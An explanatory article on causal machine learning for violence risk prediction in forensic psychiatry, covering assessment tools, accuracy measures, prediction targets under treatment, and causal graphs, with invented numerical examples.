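# Causal machine learning for predicting violence in psychiatric patients: what it adds and where its assumptions fail

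## How violence risk is predicted in psychiatry, and the question prediction leaves open

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to harm others and planning how to prevent it. It is most intensive in forensic psychiatry, which treats people whose illness and offending have brought them into secure hospitals, often instead of prison. Researchers have built hundreds of assessment tools, and most produce a score, a probability or a category such as "high risk". These outputs reflect how often similar patients became violent under the care they happened to get. A clinician choosing a treatment also needs to know how much that treatment would lower the risk. Causal machine learning aims to estimate this by combining flexible prediction algorithms with explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

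### Who uses the predictions

Clinical teams in secure hospitals use violence predictions when they decide whether to discharge a patient, how closely to follow them up and what treatment to offer. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools used with people leaving these hospitals. They point out that an assessment can speed up or delay a discharge, so an error can keep a patient locked up unnecessarily or release one who goes on to hurt somebody.

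Before a tool influences length of stay, they want evidence of high sensitivity, meaning that it flags most of the people who go on to be violent. Before it influences discharge planning or who gets follow-up, they want evidence of high specificity, meaning that it flags few of those who do not. Only nine of the 50 studies reported such figures.

Services already use risk assessments without that evidence. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* (Silva, 2020), a critical editorial by a psychiatrist at a high-security hospital in England, reports that NHS England requires secure services to complete the HCR-20 assessment and update it every six months, even for patients with no history of violence.

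### Three kinds of tool

An actuarial tool is a fixed formula. Its developers follow a sample of people, find which recorded characteristics were associated with later violence, and turn them into points. The assessor adds up the points and does not adjust the total using personal judgement. Examples include the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), the Static-99 for sexual reoffending, and OxMIV, a web calculator for people with severe mental illness. Actuarial tools rely heavily on static risk factors, such as age and past offences. Dynamic risk factors, such as symptoms, drug use or missed medication, can change. *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence* (Parmigiani, Barchielli and colleagues, 2022) describes them as better predictors of short-term violence and possible targets for treatment.

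In structured professional judgement, clinicians still use a list of risk factors but reach the conclusion themselves. The standard example is the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20). *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* describes three groups of items in the HCR-20's third version: ten historical items, such as past violence and substance use; five clinical items about the last six months, such as insight and symptoms; and five risk management items about the next six, such as housing and personal support. The assessor rates each item as present, partly present or absent and judges how much it matters for this patient. According to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, the guidelines then help the assessor write a formulation (an account of why this person might be violent), scenarios of future violence and a management plan.

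That brings the HCR-20 closer than any actuarial score to the question of what to do. But there is little evidence that using it prevents violence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* found 95 studies that focused mainly on the tool, of which 64 tested how well it predicts and only one tested whether using it changed the rate of violence. Silva adds that the only randomised trial of any tool of this kind tested a different one, START, and had a negative result.

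Ogonah and colleagues found that the ten historical items alone predicted violent reoffending about as well as all twenty, so the items that a team can act on added no visible accuracy. Acting on them could still be useful, because a factor that predicts violence weakly can be worth treating. Some strong predictors, such as a conviction at 17, can't be changed at all.

Machine learning models, the newest kind, learn the link between features and outcome from data, without anyone choosing the formula in advance. Random forests, which average many decision trees, are the most common, followed by gradient boosting (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before) and neural networks. Some models also use free text. In one Dutch study that Parmigiani and colleagues describe, words in the clinical notes such as "aggressive" and "threatening" helped predict violent episodes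 on the ward.

### How often violence happens

Most psychiatric patients never commit a violent crime. *Violence and mental disorders* (2020) reports that, over five to ten years, below 5% of patients with most diagnoses do so, compared with 6–10% of those with schizophrenia spectrum disorders or personality disorders and above 10% of those who misuse substances. In *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence*, Sariaslan, Arseneault and colleagues (2020) followed 250,419 people in Sweden from their first psychiatric diagnosis. Within ten years, about 6.5% of them were convicted of a violent crime, compared with 0.6% of matched people without a diagnosis. The yearly rate was 7.5 convictions per 1,000 patients overall and 13 to 27 per 1,000 among those with alcohol or drug use disorders.

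Rates are higher in selected groups and under broader definitions of violence. Ogonah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people discharged from secure hospitals reoffended violently at a rate of about 4% a year. On psychiatric wards, where staff record assaults that never reach a court, 14–20% of patients are violent at least once during their stay. A model trained on ward incidents therefore predicts something quite different from a model trained on convictions, even if both outcomes are labelled "violence".

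### AUC, calibration and the arithmetic of rare events

Researchers usually summarize a tool's accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who becomes violent than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ogonah and colleagues pooled independent tests of how well tools predict violent reoffending after forensic care and found AUCs of 0.69 for both the HCR-20 (version 2) and the VRAG, 0.72 for the ten historical items of the HCR-20, and 0.64 for the Static-99.

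AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool that estimated everyone's risk at double its true value would have the same AUC as an accurate one. Checking calibration would reveal the error, because in a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of the people assigned a 10% risk turn out to be violent. Only one of the 50 forensic studies reported calibration.

Neither measure alone shows what happens when the outcome is rare. Take 1,000 patients leaving secure hospitals, 40 of whom will commit a violent offence within a year, in line with the 4% rate. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.83, well above any of the pooled figures. The tool correctly flags 30 of the 40 patients who will offend, but it also flags 240 of the other 960. Only 11% of the 270 flagged patients therefore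 offend, which means eight false alarms for every correct flag. The tool is still informative, since only 10 of the 730 unflagged patients (1.4%) offend. But a service that detained everyone with a flag would detain 240 people who would not have committed a violent offence that year.

On a ward where 20% of patients become violent, the same tool flags 150 patients correctly and 200 wrongly, so 43% of the flags are right. The nine forensic studies that reported this proportion, the positive predictive value, put it between 30% and 74%. Violence must have been more common than 4% in those samples, because at that rate even the best sensitivity and specificity in the same studies would give only 18%. It was probably more common because the researchers followed people for longer.

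### What machine learning has added so far

The fullest account of the machine learning models is *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review from the University of Oxford. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues searched nine databases up to September 2025 and found 38 studies with 40 models, covering about 2.4 million people. Many of the models concern offenders in general, but eight of the studies predict violence by inpatients.

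The review's 2025 preprint, by Kozhevnikova and colleagues, reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. The version published in the *Journal of Criminal Justice* in July 2026 reports 0.50 to 0.98, which is the range to cite, although the AUCs it lists for individual models run from 0.63 to 0.99. The extremes matter less than the middle of the range, because 16 of the 40 models had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.80, little better than the older tools achieve.

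Only eight studies reported calibration. Three tested a model on data from another place or period, and performance fell each time. An American model of violent reoffending within six months dropped from 0.85 to 0.69 in a new location. The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analysed the data. The reviewers wanted at least 20 violent outcomes for every candidate predictor, but half of the models had fewer than ten. Watts and colleagues (2023) had 26 violent outcomes and 67 variables, and reported an AUC of 0.91 with no external test. With so few events, an algorithm can fit chance patterns in the sample and still appear to perform very well.

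Studies of schizophrenia have a different weakness, which is that most of them identify past violence instead of predicting future violence. *Machine Learning for prediction of violent behaviors in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Parsaei, Arvin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 studies with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.95. In 13 of them, the researchers sorted patients by whether they had been violent before the current admission or at some point since the illness began. Identifying past violence is much easier than forecasting, and it doesn't help a doctor who can find that history in the patient's file.

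Parmigiani and colleagues were more hopeful, seeing a trend across eight studies towards models performing better than structured tools. But only one of the eight studies had tested its model in an independent cohort, and the later review gives good reason to discount results without such testing. Kozhevnikova and colleagues also note that complex algorithms typically gain nothing over classic regression on routine records with a moderate number of predictors. They conclude that services should adopt none of the 40 models.

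Their recommendations include causal machine learning for predictions that need a clear causal link, where the data allow it. They expect it to help identify which risk factors can be modified, but admit that nobody yet knows how well it would work for violence. They do not think every model needs to be causal, because accurate identification alone may help a service direct its assessments, though others dispute this.

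### The question about treatment

Some of the 240 false alarms in the calculation above may not have been errors. A team that sees a high score may visit more often, change the medication or delay discharge, and this may prevent the patient from doing harm. Ogonah and colleagues point out that studies in working services can hardly separate a wrong prediction from a successful intervention. Writing about cancer care in *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) observe that an ordinary prediction model gives the chance of an outcome on the assumption that doctors go on treating patients as they always have.

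Let Y be 1 if a patient commits a violent offence in the next year and 0 if not. Let X be the patient's recorded features, and let A be 1 if the patient gets a long-acting antipsychotic injection and 0 if not. Each patient has two potential outcomes, only one of which occurs: Y(1), the outcome with the injection, and Y(0), the outcome without it.

The usual tools make a factual prediction, P(Y | X), which is the probability of violence among people with features X under whatever care they received. Prediction under intervention, which some authors call "counterfactual prediction", estimates P(Y | do(A = a), X), the probability of violence among the same people if the service gave all of them option a. The "do" means that someone sets the treatment rather than just observing it in the record. In potential outcomes notation, the same probability is P(Y(a) = 1 | X).

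The factual prediction is a blend of two risks, and past prescribing supplies the weights:

P(Y | X) = P(A = 1 | X) × P(Y | A = 1, X) + P(A = 0 | X) × P(Y | A = 0, X)

In an invented example, a man has schizophrenia and an old assault conviction, and 90% of past patients like him received the injection. Their risk of violence was 4% on it and 14% off it, and we assume for now that the injection caused the whole difference. His factual prediction is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. If a doctor reads 5% as low risk and stops the injection, his risk rises to 14%. A second man, whose violence has more to do with drinking, has a risk of 5% with or without the injection. Any well-calibrated ordinary model gives both men the same score, though stopping the injection would raise only the first man's risk.

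Comparing treated with untreated patients in real records does not easily show what a treatment causes. Doctors give injections to the patients who worry them, often for reasons that never reach the database, so the treated group may look more violent even where the drug reduces violence. The probability of the outcome among those who received a treatment, P(Y | A = a, X), equals P(Y | do(A = a), X) only under conditions that *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) lists in their standard form. The treatment must be well defined (consistency), every kind of patient must have some chance of each option (positivity), and the recorded features must account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome (exchangeability). In the schizophrenia studies, one of the two predictors that Parsaei and colleagues found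 most often was the antipsychotic dose at discharge. Doctors choose that dose partly in response to how ill or threatening the patient seems, so its role in a prediction model does not show what would happen if the doctor changed it.

More data of the same kind or a higher AUC would not help. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors who trust the model withhold radiotherapy from these patients, even though their tumours respond best to it, and the patients die sooner while the model still appears accurate.

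A doctor needs to know the difference between the two potential outcomes. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone in a population and treating no one. The conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is the same difference among people who share the features X. It is minus 10 percentage points for patients like the first man and zero for patients like the second. In a clinic with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be minus 5 points, which describes neither group. The conditional effect doesn't describe any single patient either. Among 100 people like the first man, 86 would commit no violence even without the injection, and the conditional effect doesn't identify which of the other 14 the injection would protect.

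## Choosing what the model should predict

Developers of a violence model must decide what it should estimate before they choose an algorithm. It could estimate a patient's risk under current care, the risk without a particular treatment, the risk with that treatment, or how much the treatment changes the risk. Each target serves a different decision, and a model built for one can mislead a clinician who uses it for another.

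### Four targets in one invented example

Suppose 1,000 patients leave psychiatric hospitals in a year. Some start a long-acting antipsychotic injection straight after discharge, and the outcome is any violence within 12 months. Of the 1,000, 400 are severely ill. Their risk is 30% without the injection and 15% with it, and 75% of them receive it. The other 600 are less ill. Their risk is 5% without the injection and 4% with it, and 10% of them receive it. Assume that severity is the only factor that affects both who gets the injection and who becomes violent.

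Among the severely ill patients, 45 of the 300 on the injection became violent, as did 30 of the 100 off it. An ordinary model trained on these patients' records, with severity as a predictor, would therefore predict a risk of 75 out of 400, or 18.75%, for every severely ill patient. The same calculation gives 4.9% for the less ill group.

| Target | Severely ill | Less ill | A decision it can inform |
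|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care, P(Y \| X) | 18.75% | 4.9% | Whom to assess further, and how much violence to plan for |
| Risk if untreated, P(Y(0) = 1 \| X) | 30% | 5% | Whether a patient can safely go without the injection |
| Risk under the named treatment, P(Y(1) = 1 \| X) | 15% | 4% | Whether the injection is enough by itself |
| Difference the treatment makes, E[Y(1) − Y(0) \| X] | −15 points | −1 point | Who should get the injection first if it is scarce |

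A manager planning next year's staffing needs the risk under current care. If prescribing stays the same, about 75 of the severely ill patients will become violent, but a manager who used their untreated risk would plan for 120. A doctor considering leaving one of these patients off the injection needs the untreated risk, 30%. If the team will prescribe the injection anyway and wants to know whether the patient also needs supervised housing, it needs the risk with the injection, 15%. A clinic that can afford only 100 courses needs the difference between the two risks in each group, because 100 courses would prevent violence by 15 patients in the severe group and by one in the other.

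A model can estimate risks well and still get the difference between them wrong. An error of two percentage points hardly matters in a risk of 30%, but it is twice the size of the benefit in the less ill group. Researchers proposed SYNTAX Score II to predict how much a heart patient would gain from bypass surgery compared with stents. In a conference abstract published in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), van Klaveren and colleagues report that between four and ten years after the procedure, the score predicted deaths well but not the benefit of surgery over stenting.

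### Withholding treatment because the risk looks low

Suppose the service now reserves the injection for patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The ordinary model predicts a risk of 18.75% for severely ill patients, so doctors stop prescribing the injection to them. Their risk rises to 30%, and 120 of them become violent instead of 75. The model was perfectly calibrated on the data used to build it, but the service treated its predictions as the risk without treatment when they already included the benefit of treatment.

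Retraining the model would not help, because each new model would predict risk under the previous year's treatment, which its predictions would then change. After a year without injections, the new data would put the risk among the severely ill at 30%, above the treatment threshold, and the service would treat all of them. Their risk would fall to 15%, the next model would place them below the threshold, and the doctors would stop the injections again.

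Moving the model to another region can cause a similar problem. If doctors there give the injection to only 25% of severely ill patients, the risk under current care is 26.25% (a quarter of patients at 15% and three quarters at 30%). The model's prediction of 18.75% is then too low, even though the patients and the drug are the same.

QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and family doctors in Britain use it to help decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers left out people who were already taking statins but ignored statins that patients started later. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, use that term for starting treatment later, and note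 that offering treatment to people with high scores implicitly assumes that the score is their risk without treatment.

A high risk under current care is less misleading than a low one, because it shows that substantial risk remains despite the usual treatment. But it does not show whether more treatment would help.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

In the example, everyone who gets the injection starts it at discharge. Real patients start treatment weeks or months later, often because they have become worse, and some become violent before they start it. A model that predicts at discharge cannot use these later treatments as predictors, because they haven't happened yet, but its developers still have to account for them in the data.

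van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, set out four ways of doing so. They adapted them from a guideline for clinical trials that the European Medicines Agency had released, because trials face the same problem when participants start an additional drug. Let T be the time until the event, here violence, and V the time until treatment starts. Let t be the end of the prediction period and X the patient's features at the start. The four strategies estimate different probabilities, and the dialysis column gives their results for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, with death within ten years as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment.

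| Strategy | Probability | Dialysis example | Possible use for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ t \| X) | 43% | Planning and triage while practice stays the same |
| Composite | P(min(T, V) ≤ t \| X) | 95% | Counting emergency treatment for an imminent assault as a bad outcome |
| While untreated | P(T ≤ t, T < V \| X) | 34% | Estimating violence among patients on a waiting list |
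| Hypothetical | P(T^(v=∞) ≤ t \| X) | 59–62% | Deciding whether to start treatment |

The dialysis figures come from 2,045 Dutch patients, of whom 749 received a transplant and 1,470 died. The model used only age and type of dialysis as predictors because it was meant to illustrate the method. If a patient asks about the chance of dying within ten years, the correct answer is 43% if the question allows for a transplant and about 60% if it doesn't. The 34% is the chance of dying before receiving a transplant, and the 95% is the chance of either dying or receiving one.

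The hypothetical strategy corresponds to the untreated risk in the invented example. The superscript v = ∞ means that treatment never starts. Setting v = 0, so that everyone starts treatment immediately, gives the risk under the named treatment. The difference between the two risks is the effect of treatment.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the hypothetical one of the four strategies can inform a decision to start treatment. The other three depend on how doctors prescribed in the past, and a doctor who acts on them changes the prescribing they assume. The hypothetical risk doesn't depend on past prescribing, but estimating it requires the usual causal assumptions, especially exchangeability.

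Developers often choose one of these targets without noticing. The same paper discusses a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. Five models "censored" patients at transplantation, meaning that their follow-up ended there. This targets the hypothetical risk, but none of their papers explained that or considered whether the method was valid. Three models counted deaths after transplantation and so estimated the risk under current care. Three excluded everyone who later had a transplant, although nobody can know who will have one when making a prediction. The papers on the other five didn't say how they handled transplants, so the meaning of their predicted risks is unclear.

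Censoring patients when they start treatment would be particularly hazardous in psychiatry. It estimates untreated risk correctly only if patients who start treatment would otherwise have had the same risk as patients with the same baseline features who do not. If a team starts the injection when a patient becomes suspicious and threatening, censoring removes patients from the data just as their risk rises, so the model underestimates the risk without the injection.

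To avoid such accidents, a developer can write out the target before touching the data. The target needs a population, an outcome, a period, a moment of prediction and a rule for treatment. For example, the target for adults with schizophrenia leaving a secure hospital could be the probability of a violent conviction within 12 months of discharge if they start the injection that day and stay on it, and the probability if they never start it. TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, offers little help here, because the version that the 2020 paper discusses calls only for a description of the treatments that patients received, if relevant.

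Repeated assessment complicates the rule for treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) discusses this problem in heart disease prevention, where British patients should have their risk checked every five years. Secure services in England reassess patients every six months, and by the second assessment many will already be receiving the injection. For them, "without the injection" means stopping it, and their risk after stopping may differ from that of similar patients who never started. A model meant to support decisions about both starting and stopping needs a separate target for each.

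### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A well-known example of a model built to predict the wrong target comes from general medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The methods' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

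In a project on predicting pneumonia deaths, a method that produces readable if-then rules learned from one dataset that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A doctor who relied on the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed a hospital.

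Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that failed. Their records covered only inpatients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial assigning patients at random to home or hospital would have tested this, but they considered it unethical.

No patient was harmed. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged them too risky to use. The rule-learning program had learned the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

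Researchers disagree about what the case teaches. Caruana and colleagues conclude that doctors need models they can read and edit. Their newer model of the same data again gave asthma a protective weight, which they proposed deleting or redrawing by hand. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, agree that a readable model helped to expose the problem, but they think this repair does not address its cause. The model predicted survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the chance of survival without it.

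Lasko and colleagues have the stronger argument. Editing removes only the patterns that someone notices are odd. The newer model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason. Nobody would notice a feature whose weight is in the expected direction but too small. The editor also cannot find the right weight for asthma in the records, because they include nobody treated at home. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) comes close to the same view, describing the unedited model as correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

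In psychiatry, patients with a past homicide may leave secure hospitals under such close supervision that few reoffend. A model trained on their records would then predict a low risk for them, and a team that ended the supervision for that reason would repeat the mistake about asthma.

### Changing an input in a calculator

Many risk calculators include current treatment among their questions, but the difference between a patient's predicted risk with and without treatment should not be read as the treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the answer about tablets to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The most likely explanation is that people on tablets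 had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model did not include, so the lower figure is no reason for her to stop taking them.

Suppose the invented patients' records omit severity of illness, so the model predicts violence from the injection alone. Of the 360 patients who received it, about 47 (13.2%) became violent, compared with 57 (8.9%) of the 640 who did not. Changing the input from "injection" to "no injection" therefore lowers the predicted risk by more than four percentage points. But the true risk would be 8.4% if all 1,000 patients received the injection and 15% if none did. Changing the input would give the right answer here if the model included severity, but only because severity is the sole common cause of treatment and violence. A developer who selects predictors for accuracy won't necessarily include every common cause.

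Training a model only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones, does not avoid the problem. With severity missing, a model trained on the 360 patients who had the injection would predict a risk of 13.2%, although the risk if everyone had it is 8.4%. The practice is common. In a review of models for patients on heart-lung machines, all 58 studies used only patients who had received that treatment, and in 11 of them the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

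Reading a model's coefficients as causal effects is a mistake that epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where medical papers tend to print them. *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the OxMIV calculator, reports an odds ratio of 0.62 for recent antipsychotic treatment and 1.78 for recent drug treatment of addiction. This means that, after adjustment for the other predictors, violent crime was less common among people recently treated with antipsychotics and more common among people recently given drug treatment for addiction. If these ratios were read as effects, they would imply that antipsychotics prevent violence, but also that treating addiction causes it.

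Fazel and colleagues attribute the 1.78 to confounding by indication, because people who receive these drugs tend to have severe addictions, which raise the risk. The same confounding could make the antipsychotic figure understate a real benefit. But patients who agree to take antipsychotics may be less prone to violence anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. The model cannot separate these influences from the effect of the drug. Its developers also warn against using the tool to track changes in one person's risk, because most of its items are static.

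Other researchers have nonetheless interpreted the predictors causally. *Identifying Violent Behavior Using the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence Tool* applied OxMIV retrospectively to the files of 474 patients in a Berlin prison hospital, 191 of whom had been violent there. Its discussion describes recent antidepressant treatment as having "a risk reduction effect". The study compared patients who happened to have received antidepressants with patients who had not, so it found an association and did not establish that the drugs reduced violence.

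Adjusting for more variables can also make causal estimates worse. During the covid-19 pandemic, a model based on the records of more than 17 million British adults estimated that current smokers had a lower risk of dying from the disease than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed part of the harm of smoking to that disease. Its developers had warned against interpreting the results causally, but according to the 2024 paper, some policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. Similarly, a violence model that includes both drug use and recent arrests could make drug use look less harmful if drug use leads to some of the arrests.

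These models can still be good at what they were built for. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) say in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that neither the parameters nor the predictions of an ordinary model should be interpreted causally, and that this is perfectly acceptable for many applications.

### "Counterfactual explanations" of a model

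Counterfactual explanations have a confusingly similar name and invite the same misreading. Such an explanation identifies the smallest change to a person's recorded features that would alter a model's output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares these explanations with the counterfactuals of causal inference. A causal study starts with an intervention, such as giving a drug, and estimates what would then happen to people, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with the desired output and searches for a change in the features that would produce it. That search relies on correlations in the training data, which may not match how the world works.

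Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a criminal justice tool that would have labelled a defendant low risk instead of high risk had he been over 30 and white. This explanation is useful to someone checking the tool for racial bias, but absurd as advice to the defendant. Similar explanations in psychiatry could sound more sensible and do more harm. Addiction treatment raises the OxMIV score, so it could be true that a patient would have fallen below the high-risk threshold without it. A clinician given that counterfactual explanation might take it as a reason to stop the treatment.

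Measures of "feature importance", which rank predictors by how much they contribute to a model's output, call for the same caution.

### How much psychiatry needs causal predictions

In 2025 and 2026 the *British Journal of Psychiatry* published an exchange about whether ordinary prediction models should be used at all to choose care. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones opened it in 2025 by arguing that models which ignore causes "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They imagined a model that predicts an 80% chance that a patient will gain weight on an antipsychotic. The doctor cannot work out from this figure whether to recommend exercise or change the drug, and would probably recommend exercise at 20% too.

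Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, called this conclusion overstated and misleading. Fazel led the development of OxMIV, which the argument would count against. Their main point is that a doctor can use an ordinary model to identify people whose risk remains high under current care, and other research to find interventions that reduce that risk on average. Offering such an intervention to the people at highest risk makes sense even if nobody has estimated its effect on each of them. A high OxMIV score, for example, could prompt a team to treat substance misuse, review medication more often or help with unstable housing.

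This works in the invented example. The ordinary model puts the severely ill at 18.75% and the others at 4.9%. If the service reviews those 400 severely ill patients, it will find 100 who are not on the injection, and starting it would prevent violence by 15 of them. Trials in other fields also offer some support. In another abstract in the *MEMTAB 2020* collection, Steyerberg and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 patients with heart attacks. The better drug lowered deaths by 0.2 percentage points in the quarter of patients at lowest risk and by 2.4 points in the quarter at highest risk.

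In their reply, Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones called this approach triage, not precision medicine, which should match treatments to individuals. Two patients may have the same 80% risk of metabolic syndrome (a cluster of problems such as raised blood sugar and blood fats), yet one might improve if doctors lowered the blood fats and the other only if they controlled the sugar. The same problem arises for violence with the two men in the earlier example, who both scored 5% although the injection protected only one of them. Krishnadas and colleagues added that a model's success in a new hospital does not rule out a misleading association, because the same association will appear there if doctors prescribe in the same way.

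The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The reply accepts that ordinary models can help with triage, as long as nobody presents them as guides to individual treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, and that entering a hypothetical treatment into an ordinary calculator does not give the risk under that treatment. Neither side thinks causal estimates are easy to obtain from psychiatric records, which often lack factors that affect both treatment and outcome.

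Seyedsalehi and colleagues take that difficulty as a reason to match the method to the question and keep ordinary models for questions that can be answered with them. Their critics are more pessimistic about the data. They say that routine psychiatric records typically violate the assumptions of causal methods, since insight, trauma and the doctor's preferences are unmeasured or only crudely recorded. They still want the field to work towards individual treatment effects, with models that include the main interventions and confounders and draw on randomised trials. That is a reasonable direction for research, but their pessimism about the records counts against relying on such models soon, since a biased estimate of one patient's benefit may be a worse guide than the average effect from a good trial.

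Which model a service should build depends largely on how much the benefit of treatment varies among patients with the same risk. If the injection halved everyone's risk, the patients with the highest untreated risk would also benefit most, and little would be lost by choosing patients by risk and giving them a treatment that works on average. If it did nothing for many high-risk patients, such as the man whose violence had more to do with drinking, this kind of triage would give it to people it could not help. Neither side offered data on which is true of violence.

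## Drawing the causal graph and putting events in order

A developer needs assumptions about causes as well as patient records to estimate a patient's risk with and without a treatment. A causal graph sets out these assumptions so that colleagues can check them. It has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, and the arrows may not form a loop.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct effect, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size. Critics of a graph should therefore look first at the pairs of variables it leaves unconnected.

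### A graph for antipsychotic injections and violence

To draw a graph for the earlier question of whether a long-acting antipsychotic injection, started at discharge, prevents violence over the following year, the developer begins with the injection and the violence. The developer then adds whatever could affect both, followed by the steps by which the injection might work.

Each variable that changes over time needs a date. Symptoms at discharge and symptoms three months later are separate variables, because the injection can affect only the later ones. Dates also remove apparent loops from the graph. Drug use can worsen psychosis and psychosis can increase drug use, so the graph shows drug use in January affecting symptoms in February, which affect drug use in March.

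One plausible graph has these arrows:

| Variable | Arrows lead from it to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | Injection, violence | Confounder |
| Symptoms at discharge | Injection, later symptoms | Confounder |
| Substance use at discharge | Injection, adherence, later symptoms, violence | Confounder |
| Insight at discharge | Injection, adherence | Confounder |
| Injection | Adherence | Treatment |
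| Adherence (doses actually received) | Later symptoms | Mediator |
| Later symptoms | Later anger, violence | Mediator |
| Later anger | Violence | Mediator |

Most of the arrows into the injection represent influences on doctors' choice of treatment. Doctors are more likely to offer the injection to someone with a record of assault or severe symptoms, and they may prefer it to tablets for a patient whose drug use makes missed doses likely. Patients with insight, meaning they recognise that they are ill, are more likely to accept the injection and keep coming back for it.

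Published associations fit this graph. In *Risk factors for violent crime in patients with schizophrenia*, a retrospective study, past violence and persecutory delusions were associated with a higher risk of violence, and insight and regular treatment in the previous four weeks with a lower one. *Psychiatric Symptoms and Alcohol Use in Community Violence* cites research that linked violence to the combination of substance use and missed medication across diagnoses. But many other graphs would fit these associations too. For instance, treatment may improve insight, or a supportive family may encourage both.

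### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for a variable means comparing patients who have the same value of it. This can improve or worsen the causal estimate, depending on where the variable sits in the graph.

A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. Symptoms at discharge are a confounder because they lead doctors to give the injection and also contribute, through later symptoms, to violence. An analysis that doesn't adjust for them will wrongly attribute violence caused by the illness to the injection.

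A mediator is a variable through which a treatment has some of its effect on the outcome. The man in the first example had a 4% risk of violence on the injection and a 14% risk off it. These risks would arise if 10% of patients like him relapsed on the injection and 60% relapsed off it, and if 22% of those who relapsed became violent, compared with 2% of those who didn't. Among patients who relapsed, the risk would then be 22% with or without the injection, and among those who stayed well it would be 2% either way. Adjusting for relapse would therefore make the injection look useless, even though it prevents ten violent outcomes per 100 patients.

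A collider is a variable that two others affect, and adjusting for it can create an association that does not otherwise exist. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people have severe psychosis, 200 have been violent, and the two are unrelated, then 40 people have both, 160 have only psychosis and 160 have only been violent. If a hospital admits all 360, then 20% of its 200 patients with psychosis have been violent, compared with all of the other 160, who were admitted because of violence, so psychosis looks strongly protective. Studying only people in secure hospitals amounts to adjusting for admission, so selection may explain part of the weak or even negative association between psychosis and violence in some forensic studies.

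Epidemiologists combine these requirements in the back-door criterion. The developer needs a set of variables that blocks every path beginning with an arrow into the treatment and contains nothing that the treatment affects. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In the graph above, past violence, symptoms, substance use and insight, all measured at discharge, are enough. Adherence, later symptoms and later anger must be left out. If the graph is right and omits no common causes of the treatment and violence, patients with the same values on these four variables are exchangeable.

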